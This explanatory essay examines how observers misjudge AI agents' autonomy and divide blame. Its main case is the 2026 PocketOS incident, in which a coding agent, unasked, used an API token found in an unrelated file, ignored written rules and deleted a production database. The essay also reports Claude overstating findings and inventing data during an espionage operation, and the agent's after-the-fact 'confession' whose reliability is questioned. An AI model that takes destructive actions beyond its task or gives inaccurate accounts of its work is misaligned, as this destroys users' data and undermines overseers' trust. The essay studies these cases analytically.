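# Misjudging how autonomous AI agents are, and who gets blamed as a result

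## What autonomy, responsibility and blame mean here

An AI agent is software, usually built around a large language model, that takes actions on someone's behalf, such as running commands, editing files, sending email and calling other online services. When an agent does damage, people divide the blame among the agent, the person who gave it the task, the organisation that deployed it and the companies that built it. How they divide it depends partly on how independently they think the agent acted, which they can overestimate or underestimate. Miscalibrated attribution is a name for both this mistake and the misplaced blame that can result.

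### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental businesses use for reservations, payments and customer records. The agent was Anysphere's coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described the incident on X the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The agent had been working on a routine task in the staging environment, a test copy of the software that customers do not use, when it ran into a credential mismatch. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud host. It used an API token, a string of characters that works as a key to another firm's service, which it had found in a file unrelated to the task. The deletion took nine seconds and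 also erased the backups that Railway kept on the same volume.

People had supplied all the access that the agent used. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and says he had no idea it could also delete volumes. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's Abdelwahab wrote that the token had account-wide access, the broadest kind available, and that narrower kinds existed, though Railway's set-up screens did not make the choice obvious. Crane says Railway offered no way to narrow a token. If Railway's account is right, PocketOS could have picked a safer token. But the narrower tokens Abdelwahab lists are limited to one workspace, project or environment, not to one kind of job such as managing domains.

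Railway also let API commands delete volumes immediately, although its dashboard held deleted volumes for 48 hours in case the customer changed their mind. PocketOS had relied on written rules. Crane's rules file, which he later showed on camera for ServiceNow's *Learnings from when an AI agent goes rogue*, included an instruction to the agent not to run destructive commands that the user had not requested.

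Railway recovered the data from separate disaster backups, but by then PocketOS's customers had spent a Saturday with drivers at the counter and no record of who those drivers were.

Blame could fall on the agent, on Anthropic for the model, on Anysphere for safeguards that did not hold, on Railway for the token and the delete command, on PocketOS for letting an agent work within reach of a production key, and on Crane personally for leaving the key there. Nearly all of them were blamed within days. Crane called it a Cursor failure and a Railway failure, and put off the question of the model's share. *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (Leib, 2026) reported that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, blamed a "rogue customer AI" in a statement to ABC News. Many people online blamed Crane, and the headline of Baba Aissa (2026), *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »*, translates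 as "it's entirely this guy's fault". The lawyer Jason Priebe (2026), in *The AI Didn’t Go Rogue. Guardrails Were Never There*, attributed the incident to a series of human and infrastructure failures.

### Four things "autonomous" can mean

Much of the coverage called the agent autonomous. The word can mean at least four properties, and an agent can have some without the others.

In its plainest sense, autonomy means carrying out steps without help. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines it as the extent to which an agent's design lets it operate without user involvement, and grades it by what the user still does. The user's role can be operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer, in order of increasing agent autonomy. An operator does the planning and calls on the agent for help, while an observer can only read the activity logs and press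 an emergency off-switch. The level is a design decision, so a very capable agent can operate at any of them. On paper, PocketOS had an approver, because the rules required an explicit request before anything destructive. In practice, it had an observer with only nine seconds to react.

That kind of independence is often just a setting. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026), a paper on security gaps in coding agents, describes three developers who had switched off per-command approvals because the confirmations slowed them down. Two of their agents later deleted tables in production systems. The tables were scratch copies and no harm resulted, but nothing in the set-up would have caught a worse command. An agent can also work unaided without being sophisticated. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a study of agents that could send email and run shell commands, borrows a scale on which an agent that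 completes sub-tasks alone is at level 2. It reaches level 3 only if it can also recognise when a situation exceeds its competence and hand control back to a human. On that scale, the PocketOS agent's failure to stop and ask counts against its autonomy.

A stronger property is choosing the means. The agent deleted a volume and went looking for a key, though nobody told it to do either. Saying it "chose" to do these things means only that its own output, not an instruction, determined how it did the job, and implies nothing about its inner life.

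A system that chooses its own goals is more autonomous still. *Constitutive Components for Human-Like Autonomous Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls autonomy weak when a system uses its own judgement to pursue goals set from outside, and strong when the system sets its own goals and values. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, used the same distinction in three versions of a story about a bank hack. In the first, the user tells the AI to make money by hacking accounts. In the second, the user only tells it to make money, and the AI chooses hacking. In the third, the AI chooses both the aim and the method.

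PocketOS resembles the version in which the human sets the aim and the AI finds the method. Crane wrote that the agent acted "entirely on its own initiative", which is true of the deletion but not of the task it was assigned. Fixing the credential mismatch could count as a goal the agent gave itself or as a means of finishing that task. Any long task contains smaller ones, so an observer can always find a goal of the agent's own by looking at a small enough piece. A fairer test is whether the agent's aim served the assigned task or replaced it. By every account of PocketOS, the agent's aim served the task, though badly.

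Being unstoppable is a different sort of property, because it depends on the people and systems around the agent as much as on the agent itself. In *The Law of Stop*, the legal scholar Oren Perez (2026) breaks stopping down into the technical means to interrupt a system, the authority to use them, the evidence that justifies doing so, and the question of whose knowledge counts. Two language models coded 1,213 incidents of AI harm for the study, and in roughly 80% of them nothing stopped the system. This was usually because nobody had supplied the technology or the legal authority to stop it. Incidents in which stopping was impossible even in principle were less common.

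PocketOS fits that pattern. Crane had the right to stop his own agent, but he got no warning prompt and had no delay in which to act. Railway extended its 48-hour hold to the API within days, so the missing safeguard was ordinary engineering.

Rating scales can blur these properties. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions, reproduces a scale that runs from a single automated task to all tasks "without oversight or control". The scale combines the range of things a system can do with the absence of anyone to restrain it, although the two are independent. The PocketOS agent was autonomous in that it worked unaided and picked its own method, but it had no agenda of its own, and someone could have restrained it.

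### Who answers for what

Three roles cover most of those involved. The developer makes the AI system. In this case Anthropic made the model and Anysphere made the tool around it. The deployer, here PocketOS, puts the system to work, and the user gives it its task. In a small company the same person may be both deployer and user, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469* names Crane alongside PocketOS as a deployer. Railway, which supplied infrastructure, fits none of the three roles, so anyone who divides the blame only among them will miss it. An observer judges the case without having taken part in it, as a juror, a regulator or a reader of Crane's post would.

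Something causes a harm, in the minimal sense that lawyers call but-for causation, if the harm would not have happened without it. The agent's command, the token in the file, the unguarded API route and the task itself all caused PocketOS's data loss in this sense, because removing any one of them would have prevented it. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of 487 events, treats agent failures in general as failures of a whole system, in which the model's behaviour combines with credentials, tool access and delegated authority.

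Responsibility is narrower. Someone is responsible for a harm when others can fairly hold it against them, which usually takes some control over what happened and some chance of seeing it coming. Crane was a but-for cause, since the token was his. Whether he was responsible depends largely on what he could have known about what the token permitted, and his account differs from Railway's on that point. The agent's responsibility is harder to determine. It caused the deletion, but Priebe holds that such systems have no judgement at all. If so, responsibility has to lie with the people around it or, as writers on the "responsibility gap" fear, with nobody.

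Blame is an observer's judgement that someone is at fault. Observers can blame a person who is not responsible or fail to blame one who is. Online commenters could blame Crane without settling the dispute about the token.

Liability is a legal burden, typically a duty to pay, and a party can be liable without being blamed. *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (2026), a paper on insuring AI losses, distinguishes PocketOS's own loss from the claims its customers could bring, which depend on what PocketOS promised them in its contracts. PocketOS could owe a rental firm money under such a contract even if every observer thought Railway was at fault.

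Accountability is the duty to give an account to people entitled to ask for one, and to put things right. Railway published an explanation and changed its delete command. Tom's Hardware, in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data*, read the explanation as admitting some culpability, but a company can explain and repair without conceding fault. The agent also gave something like an account when Crane asked why it had deleted the database. It wrote what he called a confession, listing the rules it had violated. In its write-up, ServiceNow warns that an agent can later compose a fluent explanation that has no causal connection to what happened, and recommends using the session logs instead. An agent also has no money to pay with and no job to lose, so even when it causes harm and attracts blame, the injured party can only sue or question people.

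Writers do not all keep these words apart. *Agents of Chaos*, for instance, uses "responsibility" to mean the accountability of humans and institutions.

### Two separate errors

An agent's actual autonomy is how far it chose its goals, means and steps without human instruction, approval or effective constraint. Its perceived autonomy is how much autonomy an observer believes it had. An observer misjudges the agent's autonomy when the two differ.

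People can overestimate an agent's autonomy. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), a machine-written entry in an incident monitor, attributes the harm to the agent's "autonomous decision" to delete an entire database and its backups. Crane describes no such decision. The agent deleted one volume, which it later said it had thought was part of staging, though that explanation may not be reliable. The backups disappeared because of where Railway kept them. The entry also doesn't mention the token.

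An estimate of an agent's autonomy can also be too low. According to *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, by the consultant Markus Brinsa (2026), US Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson said in September 2026 that when AI companies had claimed a system slipped out of human control, the audit trails later showed it doing what it had been told. That may be true of the cases Ferguson had in mind, but it would be false of PocketOS, where the agent broke its written rules. Brinsa points out, though, that the agent never exceeded the access it had.

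Someone can judge the agent's autonomy accurately and still assign blame wrongly. An observer who knows that the agent decided on the deletion by itself might conclude that PocketOS and Railway are blameless. The premise is true, but it doesn't settle who left the key within the agent's reach or who built a delete command with no delay. Another observer could start from the same premise and make the opposite mistake, reasoning that the agent is only software and so the founder must take all the blame, whatever Railway and Anysphere did.

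The two errors can cancel out. If an observer wrongly believes that the agent had a will of its own, but also thinks companies are responsible for whatever they deploy, they may blame the same parties a careful investigator would. Blame that seems sensible is therefore weak evidence that the observer understood what the agent did.

Claims about autonomy and claims about blame also need different kinds of evidence. Logs, permissions and configuration files can show, at least roughly, what an agent did on its own. Deciding whether a judgement of blame is too harsh or too lenient, such as how much PocketOS deserves, takes a moral or legal standard, and people disagree about those. Misjudged blame is clearest when the blame changes with something that should make no difference under any reasonable standard, such as whether a headline about the same facts contains the word "rogue".

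People can blame an agent more without blaming the company less. Damages can work differently, because a court that splits a fixed sum among several defendants can only increase one share by reducing another. A reader can think that PocketOS was careless, that Railway's delete command was indefensible and that Cursor's safeguards failed, without blaming any of the three less because of the others. When Carro and Lagnado had people rate a user and an AI separately, each from 0 to 100, average blame was 45 for the user and 78 for the AI, which adds up to more than 100. Other researchers have people divide up a fixed 100%, so any blame added to the agent has to be taken from someone else.

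## Why an AI agent can look more independent than it is

Most people who judge an agent never see its logs. They infer how it worked from its output or from a headline about it. Several things lead them to overestimate its independence. Agents now finish a lot of difficult work without human help, though, so observers who assume that a person must have been directing the agent can also underestimate it.

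### How much agents can do alone

The usual measure of an agent's unaided work is the time horizon, from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that staff estimate how long a human expert takes on each of a large set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, usually by paying professionals to try them. They then run the agent six times on every task and fit a curve that predicts its chance of success from the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length, measured in time for a human expert, at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success.

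The figure was about 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a figure of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, the model behind the PocketOS deletion, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In May 2026, METR warned that its tests could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours.

The hours in these numbers measure how hard a task is for a person. METR says it is wrong to read them as how long an agent can be left alone, though the mistake is easy to make. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

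The numbers are also less precise than they look on a chart. Of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, METR (2026) had timed real people on only five and estimated the rest. In March 2026, METR explained that correcting one modelling mistake had lowered recent models' figures by up to 20%. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed the data and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for an AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

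METR has also given written assessments of the strongest models. In June METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not find the model's upper limit, but still thought it probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. The model sometimes misread nuanced instructions, and it chose poor measures of success on an open-ended research task. In November METR (2026) concluded that its successor, Claude Mythos 5.2, was substantially better than Anthropic's earlier Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, but still unlikely to fully automate AI research. Anthropic could review and edit the November text, including the wording of its conclusions, before METR approved it.

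Agents do worse where success is hard to check. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added longer and more open-ended tasks. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The research group Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's work. Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch sets for employees.

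Figures from inside OpenAI show how much an agent's performance depends on whether a person is directing the work. In September the company announced that it had an automated "research intern", which OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Two months later, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), OpenAI reported that agents working without human help finished 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. A system could complete some multi-day tasks and still fail about half of the shorter ones, but human direction probably explains part of the difference too.

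Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, goes further and estimates that, at an 80% success rate, time horizons based on benchmarks are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure. The benchmark figure is extrapolated from a different index, so the exact multiple is uncertain. But longer horizons on benchmarks are consistent with METR's own finding that agents do worse on messier tasks.

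METR's time horizons measure autonomy in the plainest sense, which is carrying out steps without help. In the tests, people chose each task, wrote it so that it made sense on its own, and supplied the tools. A long time horizon therefore makes it believable that an agent did a hard job unaided, but it is not evidence that the agent came up with the job.

### Seeing a mind in software

People overestimate an agent partly because they see a mind in it. The psychologists Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner distinguished two dimensions of the minds people perceive. Agency is the capacity to think, plan and act on purpose, and experience is the capacity to feel. People see a baby, for example, as having plenty of experience but very little agency.

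*It's the AI's fault, not mine* (Joo, 2024) measured how much agency and experience people attribute to AI systems. The study gave 180 people stories based on real incidents, such as one in which software labelled photographs of Black people as gorillas. They rated the AI from 1 to 7 on agency (how far it was aware of its surroundings, could plan and could make intentional decisions) and experience (how far it had emotions and a personality). When asked directly, people on average attributed little of either to the AI, with mean ratings of 2.54 for agency and 1.57 for experience.

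However, people who saw more feeling in an AI also tended to see more planning in it (the two ratings had a correlation of 0.50). If the first impression leads to the second, an agent with a personality will look like one with intentions. In a second study, Joo tried to create that impression directly. One version of a story introduced the program that ranked hospital staff for vaccination as Tay, a tall 30-year-old man who likes hiking and Star Wars and owns a dog. The other version just called it an AI. The added details had nothing to do with how the program ranked staff.

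Real agents constantly give such cues. They write in the first person, explain themselves and apologise, as the PocketOS agent did in its "confession". A product name such as Autopilot may have a similar effect.

This is a plausible but indirect explanation of misjudged autonomy. Joo collected the data in January and February 2022, before ChatGPT existed, so the low ratings may not hold for people who now talk to chatbots every day. Joo asked what kind of mind the AI had, then whom to blame, but someone could think an agent capable of planning and still know that a person told it exactly what to do.

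### The people behind Moltbook

Moltbook, a Reddit-style forum that admitted only AI agents, opened in late January 2026. Within days its agents appeared to be debating their own consciousness, founding a religion called Crustafarianism and writing manifestos against humanity. Elon Musk called it "the very early stages of the singularity". In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) tried to work out how much of this activity people had prompted.

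Li recounts earlier grounds for suspicion. The security firm Wiz found that the site's database was open to anyone and that its 1.5 million registered agents belonged to about 17,000 human accounts. Reporters at 404 Media found that anyone could post as any agent. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute traced several of the most widely shared screenshots to human marketing accounts, or to posts that had never appeared on the site. Stewart's tracing is the most direct evidence. The ratio of agents to owners is weaker, because owning an average of 88 agents doesn't mean steering them, and nobody could write posts by hand for that many.

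Li's own method relies on timing. Moltbook's agents ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that wakes an agent on a schedule to read the site and decide whether to post. On Moltbook, these wake-ups were at least four hours apart. An agent that nobody interrupts should post fairly regularly, and prompts from a person should make the gaps between posts less even. Li measured this unevenness with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps divided by their average. Gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours give about 0.2, while gaps of 12 minutes, 18 minutes, 15 hours and 30 minutes have the same average but give more than 1.5. Li treated scores below 0.5 as autonomous and scores above 1.0 as human-influenced.

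Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% were classified as autonomous and 54.8% as human-influenced, with the rest in between. Li also traced six viral themes to their first posts, and none came from a clearly autonomous agent. The first posts about consciousness, Crustafarianism and cryptocurrency all came from accounts with irregular timing.

These percentages are less reliable than they look, because Li had no set of posts known to be prompted or unprompted against which to check the method. An agent that decided at random to post at half of its wake-ups would score about 0.7 and be excluded from the autonomous group, even if no human had prompted it. The method may also overcount autonomous agents. Those Li classed as autonomous posted a median of 11.3 times a day, although a four-hour cycle allows only six wake-ups, so some of them may have followed another schedule or been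 simple scripts.

Li's main check on the method was a 44-hour shutdown of the site, after which owners had to log their agents in again. Irregular accounts made up 87.7% of those that posted in the first six hours after the shutdown, which is consistent with people running them. But Li also reports that the autonomous share rose over the following days, and attributes the rise to scheduled agents not needing reconfiguration. That explanation contradicts the statement that every agent's login had been reset.

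Other researchers were more cautious. The Network Contagion Research Institute called the split between human and AI authorship on Moltbook "fundamentally ambiguous". *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026), a study of identity claims on the site, found one account that had posted 6,384 times in 15 days. But the study did not check that the accounts were non-human, and it limited its conclusions to text that looked agent-like. There is good evidence that people staged some of the famous posts, but it is still unknown how much of the site they steered.

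### Anthropic's espionage report

Companies that make agents also tell the public how independent those agents are. In November 2025 Anthropic said it had disrupted a spying operation, which it attributed with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers had used Claude against technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic estimated in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) that the AI had carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In Fortune, Smith (2025) described the attack as "orchestrated predominantly by artificial intelligence" and attributed that description to Anthropic.

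"Orchestrated" is an odd word for what the company described. It said people chose the targets and approved the important steps, such as moving from scouting a network to breaking into it. Claude also overstated its findings and sometimes made data up, so people had to check its results. The agent worked largely unaided and often chose its means, but the attackers alone set the goal.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, soon accused Anthropic of "scaring everyone with dubious studies" so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence, The Stack reported. LeCun's employer published open models, and Anthropic's estimate could be accurate even if he was right about its motive. A critic quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* wondered why the models gave attackers what they wanted 90% of the time when everyone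 else had to put up with flattery and stonewalling. The critic read the figure as a success rate, but it was the share of the work done by AI.

The strongest complaint was that Anthropic had focused on what its AI could do for intruders and given defenders too little detail to use. The same lack of detail makes it hard to assess the percentage of the work attributed to the AI, which depends on what counts as a unit of work. If each command counts as one unit, a program that sends thousands of them will always appear to do nearly all the work, and the decision to attack a particular ministry will count for as much as a single network scan.

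Outsiders ran into a similar problem a year later. METR reported in November 2026 that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic, but the published study was heavily redacted. Naam complains that Anthropic insisted on removing the most compelling evidence.

The public's only estimate of how much of the espionage work the agent did comes from Anthropic, which makes Claude and drew the estimate from its own records. Anthropic had some reason to be embarrassed by the attack and some reason to advertise what Claude could do. Its report is decent evidence that an agent did much of the labour in a real intrusion, but not strong evidence for the figure of 80 to 90%.

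### What the output leaves out

Even when nobody stages or exaggerates anything, an agent's output shows very little of what produced it. On Moltbook, for example, many agents wrote affectionately about "my human". The phrase appeared in SKILL.md, an instruction file that the site supplied to every agent, which suggested that they "share something you helped your human with today". A reader who saw only the posts could easily think the agents had developed the custom among themselves.

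The same file included a suggestion to start a discussion about "AI/agent life". An agent could therefore begin musing about its existence because of the site's suggestion, without a person prompting it at the time and without coming up with the topic itself. Li's timing method can't detect this kind of direction, because an agent that follows written suggestions on schedule looks autonomous. Each agent also had a second file, SOUL.md, that set its tone and interests, and forum readers saw neither file.

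Readers may also have seen a disproportionate number of posts that closely matched the file's suggestions. These made up only about 2.5% of all posts but averaged 38 upvotes, compared with 8 for the rest.

Permissions are just as hard to see. Nothing in the PocketOS deletion itself showed that people had supplied the agent's access. The effects of training are even harder to trace, because no file shows them. Models have learned from a great deal of human writing about consciousness, so an agent's post on the subject need not reflect an aim of its own, even if nobody requested it.

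These inputs clearly exist and shape what agents do, since anyone with access can read the instruction files and permission settings. It is less certain how much they mislead observers. Li counted posts and upvotes but did not ask readers what they believed, and the suggested topics might have been popular anyway.

### Taking a capable agent for a mere tool

The opposite mistake is to assume that an agent does only what someone tells it to do. PocketOS's setup would have suited software like that. A powerful token in an unrelated file is a modest risk if only a script with fixed steps can use it, because the script will never search for it. But an agent that hits an obstacle may search for a way around it, as this one did. Observers can make the same mistake and look for a person who ordered the deletion, though nobody did.

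People who follow the field closely can underestimate agents too. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the best model's 50% time horizon on software tasks would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Less than two months later, with Opus 4.6 measured at about 12 hours, Cotra called the forecast much too conservative. Cotra had misjudged what future models would be able to do, not how independently an agent acted in a particular case. PocketOS is only one example of the second kind of error, and it doesn't show how common that error is.

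## How people decide whom to blame

Blame depends partly on how autonomous an observer believes an agent to be, but also on other factors. Psychologists and economists had studied these for decades before AI agents existed, nearly always in cases where the one being blamed was a person. Their work helps explain why believing that someone else acted freely can reduce the blame placed on the person who started the events, and it shows how strong this effect is between humans.

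### The path model

*A Theory of Blame* (Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe, 2014) describes blame as the result of a series of questions. An observer notices that something has violated a norm, as when a company loses its customers' records, and asks whether anyone caused it. If no one did, the observer may be angry or upset but has nobody to blame. If someone did, the observer asks whether they did it on purpose. If the act was intentional, the observer considers the person's reasons. Self-defence lowers the blame, while selfishness or revenge raises it. If the act was unintentional, the observer asks whether the person had an obligation to prevent the harm and whether they were able to, both by foreseeing it and by physically stopping it. On this account, people blame someone for an accident only if the person had both the obligation and the ability to prevent it.

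Malle's group tested the order of the questions by giving people short accounts of bad events and letting them ask whatever they wanted to know. People mostly asked about causes first, then about intention once they knew someone had caused the event, and then about reasons once they knew it was intentional. The same priorities appeared when people had only two seconds to accept or refuse each piece of information. In another experiment, people read that Eric broke Monica's arm, which most people take to be an accident. They judged him, then learned a new fact. They revised their judgement more slowly when the fact was a reason for breaking the arm than when it concerned whether Eric could have avoided it. That fits the model, because an observer who learns of a reason has to reconsider whether the act was intentional.

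These experiments are good evidence about the order in which people ask questions, but they don't show how people divide blame among several parties. The model does seem to rank the parties to AI harms fairly well. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of parties and found that mock jurors gave the higher-ranked one at least as much fault as the other 84% of the time.

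How autonomous an AI agent seems can affect several steps in deciding whom to blame. An observer has to decide whether the agent can be blamed at all. According to Malle and colleagues, that requires being able to understand and remember norms and adjust one's behaviour to them, which is why people excuse infants. Someone who sees the agent as a tool will look for the person using it, while someone who sees it as an independent actor may ask what it was trying to do and why.

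Whether an agent acted unasked also changes what observers ask about the people involved. If Crane had ordered the PocketOS deletion, an observer would ask about his reasons. Since the agent did it unasked, the observer asks whether Crane should and could have prevented it. Few would deny that a founder should protect his customers' data, so the argument is mostly about whether he could have, including what he could have known about the token. An observer who thinks nobody could have predicted or stopped the agent will blame him little.

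But an agent's autonomy can also give people reason to blame its user. Malle and colleagues point out that knowing about a risk can create an obligation to take special care. A user who believes an agent is likely to act on its own therefore has more reason to restrict it. So the path model doesn't imply that people will blame the humans around an agent less when it seems more autonomous.

### When blame comes before the evidence

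*Culpable Control and the Psychology of Blame* (Alicke, 2000) uses much the same factors but treats them as kinds of control. An observer considers how freely and deliberately someone acted, how much the act contributed to the harm, and how far the person wanted and foresaw the result. An AI agent's independence would weaken a user's control over the harm, since the agent's own steps come between the instruction and the result, and the user may not foresee them.

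Alicke adds that people can be to blame for giving up control. Someone who locks himself out of the house with an appliance running can't excuse the fire by saying he couldn't get back in. By the same reasoning, a developer who switches off an agent's approval prompts can't excuse a command the agent ran by saying there was no chance to refuse it.

Alicke and Malle disagree mainly over what comes first. Alicke holds that observers immediately feel sympathy or dislike in response to the harm and the people involved, then interpret the evidence in a way that favours blaming whoever they dislike most. They may exaggerate that person's control, or accept weaker proof of it. If so, perceived autonomy could be a result of blame as well as a cause of it. An observer who already resents an AI company could understate the agent's independence to keep the company responsible, and one who fears AI could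 overstate it.

In a 1992 study by Alicke, people read about a speeding driver who had an accident. They judged him to be more of a cause of it if he was hurrying to hide cocaine than if he was hurrying to hide a present for his parents. Malle and colleagues reply that people may have assumed the man with the cocaine drove faster or less carefully, which would be a sensible inference, not a bias. The study didn't measure what they assumed. In later work by Nadler, participants blamed a culprit with a bad character more when each of them read about only one person, but not when they read about both a good and a bad character who had caused the same harm.

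Malle's group also tested for an urge to blame by giving people new facts after an initial judgement. Someone who wanted to blame should resist mitigating facts and welcome damning ones. In four studies, people adjusted their judgements about equally in both directions and ended up agreeing with a control group that had received all the facts at once. This is decent evidence against a general urge to blame, though people may be less willing to revise their judgement of a company they dislike than of a stranger in a story. Spellman's *Blame, Cause, and Counterfactuals* suggests a compromise in which people repeatedly revise their judgements of blame and cause in light of each other.

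The dispute matters for correcting mistaken blame. If Malle is right, showing people the logs should change whom they blame, but if Alicke is right, some will interpret the logs differently instead. *Cognitive Blame Is Socially Shaped*, a restatement of the path model, stresses that communities expect people to justify their blame with evidence. After an AI incident, however, the best evidence usually belongs to one of the companies under suspicion, so outsiders have trouble checking whether blame is justified, whichever view is right.

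### A free act late in the chain

In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern discuss an example from the legal theorists H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. Someone throws a lit cigarette into bracken near a forest, and the bracken catches fire. As the fire is about to go out, a second person deliberately pours oil on it, and the forest burns down. Hart and Honoré hold that only the second person caused the forest fire, even though without the cigarette there would have been no flame to pour oil on.

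Intuitively, a person who acts freely and deliberately could have chosen not to. The cigarette leads to a burnt forest only if somebody happens to choose to make things worse, so its link to the outcome is fragile. An observer who traces the harm back to a person who could have walked away has little reason to look further.

Experiments broadly show that people favour deliberate human acts over natural events when they pick out a cause, according to Carro and Lagnado's review of earlier work. Lagnado and Channon found in 2008 that people rated intentional and foreseeable actions in a causal chain as more causal and more blameworthy than unintentional actions or physical events.

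People also tend to blame whoever acted last, but not always. In a 2024 study by Cheung and colleagues, participants generally blamed the person who carried out a wrong rather than the person who instigated it. *Allocating moral responsibility to multiple agents* (2020) suggests this is because those who carry out a plan directly cause the outcome and know what they are trying to achieve, even if they don't know why. However, Reuter and colleagues found that the order hardly mattered if the earlier person had broken a norm and the later one had not. Alicke cites older research in which early events seemed to count for more, especially when each event led directly to the next. One way to reconcile these findings is that a later act takes blame away from earlier ones mainly when people see it as a new and wrong choice.

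Observers can misjudge whether an AI agent's act is a fresh choice. Alicke describes a similar fire in which a strong breeze, rather than a second person, fans the flames. People who see an agent's act as more like pouring oil will tend to blame the agent, and people who see it as more like the breeze will look back to the person who set it going, like the one who dropped the cigarette. Consistent with this, Carro and Lagnado's participants blamed the user more than the AI when the AI merely carried out a hack the user had ordered, even though the AI acted last.

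### Acting through other people

Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, measured how much blame people can avoid by handing a decision to someone else. They ran seven versions of a game with 920 students in Zurich. Each group of four shared 20 points, which were worth real money. One player, the dictator, could choose a fair split of 5 points each or an unfair split, which gave the dictator and a second player 9 points each and the two receivers 1 point each. In the main version, the dictator could also pass the choice to the second player, who then had to make it. One receiver could then spend a point to take up to seven points from the other players, in any combination.

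When the second player chose the unfair split, receivers mainly punished that player and hardly punished the dictator, who had delegated the choice and had just as much to gain from it. Dictators apparently expected this, because they delegated three times as often when receivers could punish. In a ten-round version, receivers did not punish delegators more as they gained experience, and delegation became more common.

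In another version, the dictator could delegate only to a computerised die, which chose the unfair split with probability 0.4. Delegating to the die still reduced the dictator's punishment, but by less than delegating to a person did. If the result carries over to AI, a user should escape more blame when people think the agent made a choice than when they think of it as a machine with unpredictable output. Delegating was only slightly less effective at reducing punishment when the dictator could not choose the unfair split directly, which made delegating the least kind option available.

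The game may exaggerate how much blame shifts to the second player. A receiver who took the full seven points from the second player had none left to take from the dictator, so the measure shares some of the drawbacks of making people divide a fixed 100% of the blame. The second player also profited from the unfair split, so receivers could resent a selfish motive that an AI agent would not have.

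People can shed blame by acting through an intermediary, even one who has no real choice. In a 2011 experiment by Coffman, which Bartling and Fischbacher summarise, a dictator could share $10 with a recipient or take money from an intermediary. The intermediary then had to do the sharing, but kept at least the amount the dictator had taken. If the dictator took the full $10, the intermediary had nothing left to share. An onlooker who could punish only the dictator still punished less than when the dictator had kept the $10 without involving an intermediary. So if people blame a user less because an AI was involved, they have not necessarily overestimated its autonomy, since any intermediary may be enough to reduce blame.

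Intermediaries don't always shield decision makers from blame. In Garofalo and Rott's *Shifting Blame?*, a spokesperson announced the decision but did not make it. Where there was room to shift blame, receivers punished both the decision maker and the spokesperson more often and more heavily when the spokesperson announced an unfair split than when the decision maker did. Garofalo and Rott attribute this to how the spokespeople delivered the news.

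In *Dirty work, clean hands*, Paharia, Kassam and colleagues (2009) found that people in some conditions judged harm done through others more leniently than harm done directly. In their first three experiments, the leniency appeared when each person judged only one case, which favours intuitive judgement, but not when people judged both cases side by side, which favours reflection. Nadler's character effect also depended on seeing one case at a time. Most people who read about an AI incident see only that case, without a matching one in which a person did the same damage by hand, so these are the conditions in which acting through an intermediary should reduce blame most.

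### Putting numbers on responsibility

The computer scientists Chockler and Halpern give a formula for how responsible an act is for an outcome. An act that was not a cause has a responsibility of 0. Otherwise its responsibility is 1/(*k* + 1), where *k* is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that act. In an election won by 6 votes to 5, changing any winning vote would change the result, so *k* is 0 and each winning voter has a responsibility of 1. If the vote is 11 to 0, five other people would have to switch sides before one vote could decide it, so *k* is 5 and each voter has a responsibility of 1/6.

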